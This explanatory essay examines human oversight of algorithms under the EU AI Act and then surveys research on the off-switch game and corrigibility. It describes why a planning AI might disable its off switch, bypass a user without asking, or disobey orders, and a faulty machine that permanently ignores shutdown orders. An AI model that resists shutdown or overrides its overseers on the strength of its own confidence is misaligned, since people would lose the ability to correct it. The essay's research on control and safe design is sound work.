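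One reason for human oversight is that somebody must answer for a decision. If a program wrongly refuses a disabled man his benefits, he can reasonably expect an explanation and an apology from someone who could have acted differently. This is a good reason to make a person responsible for the program, but a weaker reason to have an official approve every refusal, because the head of the agency could answer for the program just as she answers for the agency's written rules.

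People must be able to contest automated decisions about them. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people often receive no notice of these decisions and have no real chance to inspect or challenge them. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Many laws of this kind also let people request human review after an automated decision.

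Unlike routine oversight, such a review can draw on facts that the man knows about his own case but the official who approved the refusal never saw. But Green objects that it puts the burden of seeking a review on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do so. Appeals also rarely uncover a program's errors in people's favour, because few people complain about those.

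A third reason concerns public authority. Judges, teachers and social workers have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and these aims conflict. Green argues that public agencies owe their legitimacy partly to their expertise and adaptability, which a program following fixed rules lacks. The argument is persuasive for a decision such as whether to take a child from her parents, where someone has to weigh aims that no legislature has ranked, but much less so for a parking fine. A rule passed by an elected parliament arguably has more democratic authority than an official's discretion, even if a machine applies it.

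These reasons support having people who are responsible for the system, hear complaints and decide the cases that require judgement, but they do not show that a person must check every decision.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They proposed two conditions for it.

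The tracking condition requires the system to change its behaviour when the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, or the relevant facts about its surroundings, call for a change. The tracing condition requires that every outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is able to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

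Suppose a city renews residents' parking permits automatically if their address and car are unchanged, and sends all other applications to a clerk. The city wants residents to keep their permits, and the program checks the facts relevant to that aim. A manager has tested the program, knows where it goes wrong and accepts responsibility for its mistakes. The program meets both conditions even though nobody reviews most renewals.

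Suppose the city also buys software that scores housing benefit applications by their risk of fraud. A clerk must approve every refusal, but he sees only the score. The score rises for anyone who has moved recently, including a woman who has just left a violent husband. Even with the clerk's approval, the software fails the tracking condition because it ignores a reason for moving that the city would consider decisive. His approval also does not make it meet the tracing condition if the manager who bought it could not learn how it works and its developers knew nothing about how the city would use it.

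The account usefully draws attention to how a system is designed and bought, while Article 14 concentrates on the person overseeing it in use. But the account does not settle whose reasons count when the city and the applicant disagree, or how well the responsible person must understand the system. Green cites a similar complaint from the weapons debate, where many support "meaningful human control" without a consensus on what it involves.

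### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. He included the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but not the final text.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add an official who approves whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities say that such automatic approval does not count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

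The documents that call for meaningful oversight are closest to Article 14. They generally give the overseer three tasks, and Green cites evidence that each is difficult or unhelpful.

| Expectation | In Article 14 | Evidence that Green cites |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule the system when it is wrong | Disregard, override or reverse the output | People often reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice |
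| Understand the system | Know its capacities and limits, interpret its output | Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more |
| Avoid relying on it too much | Remain aware of automation bias | The bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify |

Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Judges often override risk scores in ways that make decisions worse, as the bail studies also found. An algorithm can also influence people who don't defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. The power to override the algorithm does little to prevent this, because the overseer believes she has made up her own mind.

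Green also finds a contradiction in the guidance on overrides. Some regulators hold that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions count as solely automated. But, as with approval prompts, one would expect frequent agreement if the algorithm is usually right. Green argues that if people must often override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests when he concludes that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. He mentions a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors. Clinicians also improved on the AI in three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected. Green calls it an open empirical question how much oversight could improve with better design and training. His evidence still justifies requiring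 proof that oversight works before anyone relies on it.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence serves no purpose, and the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply to any score that does. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

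These cases show institutions using human oversight as a defence, but not that the institutions would have given up their algorithms without it. Nobody seems to have tested this. The criticism is strongest for systems whose purpose is itself objectionable. If mass facial recognition violates people's rights, overseers who correct every false match would make it more accurate and harder to oppose without making it more legitimate.

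Oversight can also shift blame onto the human operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she writes that this person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The operator takes the blame for acting last, although other people decided how the system worked and how much time the operator had.

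Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green recounts that the three companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation and said the technology had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were at fault, but the people who bought and deployed such a system were more responsible for the risk.

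A rule like the AI Act's two-person check would have left much of that risk in place. Of 100 matches, 96 are false and 4 are true. Suppose a checker rejects 80% of the false matches and accepts all the true ones. One checker passes about 19 false matches and the 4 true ones. A second, independent checker reduces the false ones to about 4, so roughly half of the confirmed matches are still false. If the second checker trusts the first, about 19 false matches remain.

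Whether an overseer deserves blame depends on whether she could have done better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for an overseer to be effective. She needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers the means and the knowledge fairly well. It does not cover how many cases she reviews per hour, whether she is tired, or whether her employer penalises her for delays.

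The Act partly protects overseers from unfair blame by making providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An operator who could not understand the system can therefore argue that someone else breached a duty. But a provider that supplied a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button can argue that the operator was responsible for the rest. The outcome will depend largely on whether anybody measured what overseers could achieve in the conditions they were given.

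### Testing overseers before relying on them

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to make a written case that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

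The appropriate human role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion, the algorithm should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse. People should decide alone when a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should make the decision themselves unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. Some uses should be banned however accurate the algorithm is.

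Green wants to test human oversight first with laypeople in a laboratory, then with professionals, and again after the system is in use. None of the 41 documents required a test before deployment. Testing is his best proposal, though a council can still approve a bad system, and an agency that wants an algorithm should not be the only one to test it.

Such tests are feasible but slow. Suppose a system makes an error in 1% of cases and a tester wants to plant errors at the same rate, since people watch more carefully when they find errors often. Planting 100 errors then requires 10,000 cases. At two minutes per case, one person would need about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, to review them. If the overseers catch 90 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 83% and 95%. Ten people could finish in a week, but the test would then measure the group's catch rate and reveal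 little about any one person's.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers from several disciplines, defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a trained person and a stop button are not enough. The framework distinguishes taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, the most demanding form, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy requires the overseer to leave correct outputs alone, so a test of it would have to measure how often the overseer overrides correct outputs as well as how often they catch errors.

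Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a developer might watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer could order the hospital to retrain the system. Some errors are visible only across many cases. If a lender's software rejects 30% of men and 36% of equally qualified women, each rejection may look reasonable on its own. But with 1,000 applicants of each sex, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

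The framework is a proposal and comes without data on how many errors overseers catch when an organisation adopts it. Faas and colleagues studied what overseers need by asking people to check an AI's marking of student tests. In four workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many first tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Marking everything again also cancels the work saved by using the AI. Participants wanted a clearer idea of their task, more insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The researchers did not measure whether meeting these needs helps overseers catch more errors.

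Even a good test result may not last. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents wear down the attention, skill and awareness that overseers need. Users have to judge an agent's steps while doing their own work, and the agent produces records faster than they can read them. Developers may also train later models on people's feedback, so careless approvals could teach those models to repeat the mistakes people missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, having them practice to preserve their skills, and designing interfaces that make them pause at important points.

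The position paper draws much of its evidence from older automation, chatbots and people's own reports, not from studies that follow the overseers of agents over time. The colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to establish such a decline even among doctors whose results are recorded. But the possibility is serious enough that regulators should expect deployers to repeat the initial test, including after a change of model.

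### What the law can achieve with a low catch rate

Suppose overseers catch only 14% of errors, about the rate of the testers who approved Claude Code's commands. If a system makes 100 errors, the overseers correct 14, while a provider that halves the error rate prevents 50. The AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and risk management could therefore protect people better than Article 14. The Act seems to allow for this, since Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. Green's complaint that oversight replaces scrutiny of the algorithm thus applies less to the Act than to laws whose only requirement is a human decision-maker.

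Low catch rates also matter less when a fault recurs because, as with coding agents, one person who notices it can warn the others. Someone must then collect these warnings and have the authority to stop the system for everyone. Article 14 requires that the system can be stopped, and the Act requires deployers to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think its use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A fault that overseers consistently overlook would still get through, so complaints from the people affected are an important second source of warnings.

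The law can also make organisations answerable for their decisions even when human overseers catch few errors. It can require an organisation to keep records, explain a decision and give an official the authority to reverse it. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions. These measures help the man who lost his benefits even if the official who first approved the refusal noticed nothing wrong.

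Regulators need measurements to judge whether oversight makes a system safer. The Act instructs the Commission to issue guidelines on requirements that include Article 14. Those guidelines could ask providers to report how often overseers catch errors and how often they wrongly override correct outputs, measured under realistic workloads. If a system is acceptable only because people are expected to catch its errors, and tests show that they miss most of them, regulators should keep it off the market until the provider has made the system itself safer.

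## The off-switch game: when a machine should accept a human's stop command

The AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. A simple machine does not resist being switched off, because it cannot foresee a shutdown, but a system that plans ahead might. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that can plan how to fetch coffee can also work out that it will fail if someone switches it off first. It then has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

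*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason not to disable its off switch. It models the problem as a game between one machine and one human. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution for it. The machine's objective is to get her as much value as possible.

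The machine can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

### Why deferring to a perfect judge never costs anything

Without the human, the machine would act if the action's expected value, E[U], is positive and switch itself off otherwise, so it can expect max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0).

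Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if the machine considers both good and bad outcomes possible. This is a case of a general theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive.

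Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Acting is worth 1 on average, though it has a 31% chance of being harmful. Deferring is worth μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. This gives 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. The gain of 0.40 is the average harm the human prevents.

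### How many mistakes the human can make

Suppose the human errs with probability e, whatever the value of U. When she errs, she allows the harmful actions and blocks the good ones, which is worth −0.40 on average. Deferring is then worth 1.40 × (1 − e) − 0.40 × e, which is more than 1 only if e is below about 22%. This is the break-even rule with the machine's beliefs in place of measured error rates.

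| Standard deviation of U | Chance that acting does harm | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 2.15 | 35% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.004 | 0.4% |

Acting is worth 1 in every row. As the machine becomes more confident, the human has to be more reliable for deferring to be the better choice, and hardly any reviewer errs in only 0.4% of cases. A completely certain machine should defer only to someone who never errs. A machine that keeps learning what the human wants will therefore have less and less reason to defer to her, even if her judgement stays the same.

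If the machine's confidence is justified, this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has reliable information about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

The bottom row also shows how fragile the incentive to defer is when asking reduces the payoff. Deferring to a perfect judge gains only 0.004 there, so the machine should act without asking if a question would reduce the payoff by more than 0.4% of the action's value.

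### Mistakes when little is at stake

People's error rate probably depends on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier judgement. With β = 1, she wrongly blocks an action worth 0.1 almost half the time, but an action worth 5 only 0.7% of the time.

Such mistakes do much less damage. If U has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, this human errs in about 20% of cases. Deferring to her is worth 1.21 because her mistakes cluster where U is close to zero. It would be worth 1.03 if they were spread evenly over all values of U.

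The paper derives a general condition for normal beliefs. Deferring pays when

σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules what the machine would have done on its own. The right-hand side is what the machine would lose if random faults triggered the switch as often as she does. In the example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.35, so the machine gains 0.21 by deferring.

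For this kind of human, the condition simplifies to β < σ²/(2|μ|). At that limit, her overall error rate equals the machine's chance of being wrong if it decided alone, so the machine does better by deferring as long as she errs less often than it would. With a standard deviation of 2, she can be wrong in up to 31% of cases instead of 22%, and with a standard deviation of 0.5, in up to 2.3% instead of 0.4%. These limits are higher, but a confident machine still has less reason to defer.

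The assumption suits a choice between two similar restaurants better than an approval prompt. The testers who supervised Claude Code approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, although nothing real was at stake for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and the normal distribution. It finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics, regardless of what the machine believes or how the human errs.

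Designers could try to preserve the machine's incentive to accept a stop command by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the machine then produces less value, because it discards what it knows about the human's wishes. The loss grows with the number of options the machine has to choose from. They conclude that this underconfidence makes a machine ineffective, even though overconfidence would make it hard to correct.

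### When obedience costs value

The human decides only once in the off-switch game, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders and learns from them what its owner wants. The paper defines the autonomy advantage as the extra value the machine produces by acting on its own estimate of its owner's preferences instead of following the latest order. An obedient machine therefore has an autonomy advantage of zero.

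If the machine's model of the human is correct, its advantage over a machine that always obeys is never negative. The advantage is positive unless she always gives the best order, because the machine can use all her earlier orders to recognise a mistake. For example, someone who has asked for decaffeinated coffee on 40 evenings and then asks for regular may have misspoken. In the long run, the machine obeys only the orders that are right. The worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

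If the user is working a night shift, a machine whose model includes the time of day but not her work schedule will "correct" an order that was right. Milli and colleagues simulated such gaps by removing some of the features that determined the human's preferences. The machine then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The machine became more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

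Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model often can't explain them, it is probably missing something, and the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

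### What a machine cannot learn from its own confidence

A machine with a bad enough model can pass this test. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as the same action. It observes the human repeatedly choosing the good action, and its predictions look perfect. When it starts to act on its own, it chooses the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

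In Carey's main example, a machine has a 10% chance of a programming error. It can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The error reverses a sign, so a faulty machine calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky path is worth −50. These cases alone reduce the expected value by 2.5, more than the machine can gain in all the others.

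Adding a stop button halfway along the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to lose value by stopping. The theorem about deferring still holds given the machine's beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong, and nothing the human does will correct them. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the stop command, the human can order the safe path and then stop any machine that takes the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the places where the button works, it will, and the loss returns.

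If the reward for stopping is large, even a machine that works properly will choose to stop and so produce nothing. Carey also tested a reward equal to what the machine would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the machine slightly better off, for example because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

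The same problem can arise in the off-switch game. Suppose a machine's belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the human errs in 5% of cases. By the machine's calculation, deferring is worth 0.95 and acting is worth 1, so it should act. But suppose its model also has a probability q of being broken, in which case the action is worth −10. Acting is then worth 1 − 11q and deferring about 0.95 − 1.45q, so deferring is better if q is more than about 0.5%. At 10%, the rate in Carey's example, acting is worth −0.1 and deferring 0.81.

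The machine's standard deviation doesn't include q, because the same model produced both the estimate and the confidence in it, so a broken machine can report the same confidence as a sound one. Designers can design the machine to allow for faults in its model, which would make it less certain and more likely to defer, but they can do this only for faults they have thought of.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why uncertainty may not make a machine defer. The machine might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring will teach it what people want.

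A machine's confidence therefore cannot justify ignoring people unless somebody has checked it against outside evidence. In the example, showing with 95% confidence that q is below 0.5% would take about 620 consecutive decisions without such a fault, and the test would provide little evidence about other kinds of situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar approach for AI agents. Developers would relax approval requirements only when data on an agent's performance support it, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The toddler example is compatible with this, because the carmaker and the parents can decide that the child gets no off switch, rather than leaving that decision to the car.

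Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The machine should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. This seems the right priority, since engineers are much more likely to get one small module right than a complete model of human preferences.

### When each side knows something the other does not

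The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

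| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version will refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with the new version will agree. The average value of this policy is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. That policy has an average value of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and the user can infer from being asked that the code is new. So an assistant that shares all of a user's goals can have a reason to bypass her even when she is perfectly rational.

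If one side knows everything the other does, that side can make every decision without loss. If the assistant told the user which code it has and always asked, the average value would rise to 2. In this example, giving the user better information is therefore preferable to giving the assistant autonomy, provided she has time to take it in.

Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the user at first sees only whether hers is version 1 or 2, and the assistant does best to ask about both kinds of code. Once she can see the full version number, it does best to ask about only one kind. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant still always asked. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send short messages can have the same effect. Within the model this is harmless,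 since the value never falls when both sides play as well as possible. In practice, the assistant's estimates of the values could be wrong, and a human who sees fewer decisions has fewer chances to notice.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the machine gets its information. The human, who has no incentive to lie, states preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and a machine-learning model estimates her tastes from them. The analysis confirms that the machine must remain uncertain about her tastes, or it will disable its off-switch.

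Real supervision also involves many decisions in a row. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check. The machine learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act when it is low. Because its incentive to ask comes from the rewards rather than from uncertainty about what the human wants, its behavior depends on someone having set the rewards well.

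### Human control as a goal in itself

In all these games, the machine has a reason to preserve human control only if it expects the human to improve its decisions. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the machine accept correction regardless of what it believes. They call such a machine corrigible, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. Under their definition, quoted in *Human Control* (2023), a corrigible machine must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it must preserve their ability to shut it down even as it creates new subsystems.

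Getting a machine to accept a stop command is harder than it sounds. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly sets the goal of a machine that never prefers to block or cause a shutdown. The non-Archimedean utilities in its title are ones in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

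*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a strict ranking of this kind. The machine puts waiting for the human first, then keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never compensate for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game this machine always waits, even if the human makes mistakes.

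Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, since a machine can obey every stop command and still do harm on average. The guarantee that people benefit holds only if the human is vigilant, meaning that she presses the switch whenever she has reason to expect that stopping would be better. Few of the reviewers in the coding and colonoscopy studies would meet that standard.

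A further theorem covers machines that learn these priorities imperfectly. It limits the probability of a failure to a constant times the largest error in what they learned, across all possible situations. A reversed sign like the one in Carey's example would make this limit too high to be informative. The theorem is useful only if the designers already know that the machine has learned its priorities almost correctly in every situation.

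*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes how the machine evaluates its actions. The machine predicts the reward each action would bring if it could prevent any change to its goals at no cost, then pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. Resisting a change earns nothing extra, because the prediction already assumes no change. Hudson proves that such goals also give the machine an incentive to allow overrides in the middle of an action. The goals led to corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models that received them in a prompt. These results are encouraging, but a language model that follows such a prompt in a test might not follow it when it has a strong reason to do otherwise.

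A more ambitious idea is to make human control the machine's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines power as the ability to pursue many different goals, and designs a measure of people's long-term power. The measure gives less credit for power that is unequally distributed or at risk. The machine increases this measure "softly", rather than maximizing it regardless of the consequences. The paper suggests that this might be safer than having a machine pursue people's utility directly. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), proves how certain desirable properties restrict the form the measure can take.

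A machine designed to protect people's power, meaning the range of goals they can pursue, would have a reason to preserve an off switch even if it were certain that nobody would use it well. The off-switch game cannot provide that reason. But protecting people's power can conflict with letting them do what they want. If a woman gives most of her savings to her children, she reduces the range of goals she can pursue later, so the machine might obstruct the gift, depending on how its designers define and weigh power. The measure of power is also a model that can contain errors, so the machine would still need an off switch that works when the model is wrong.
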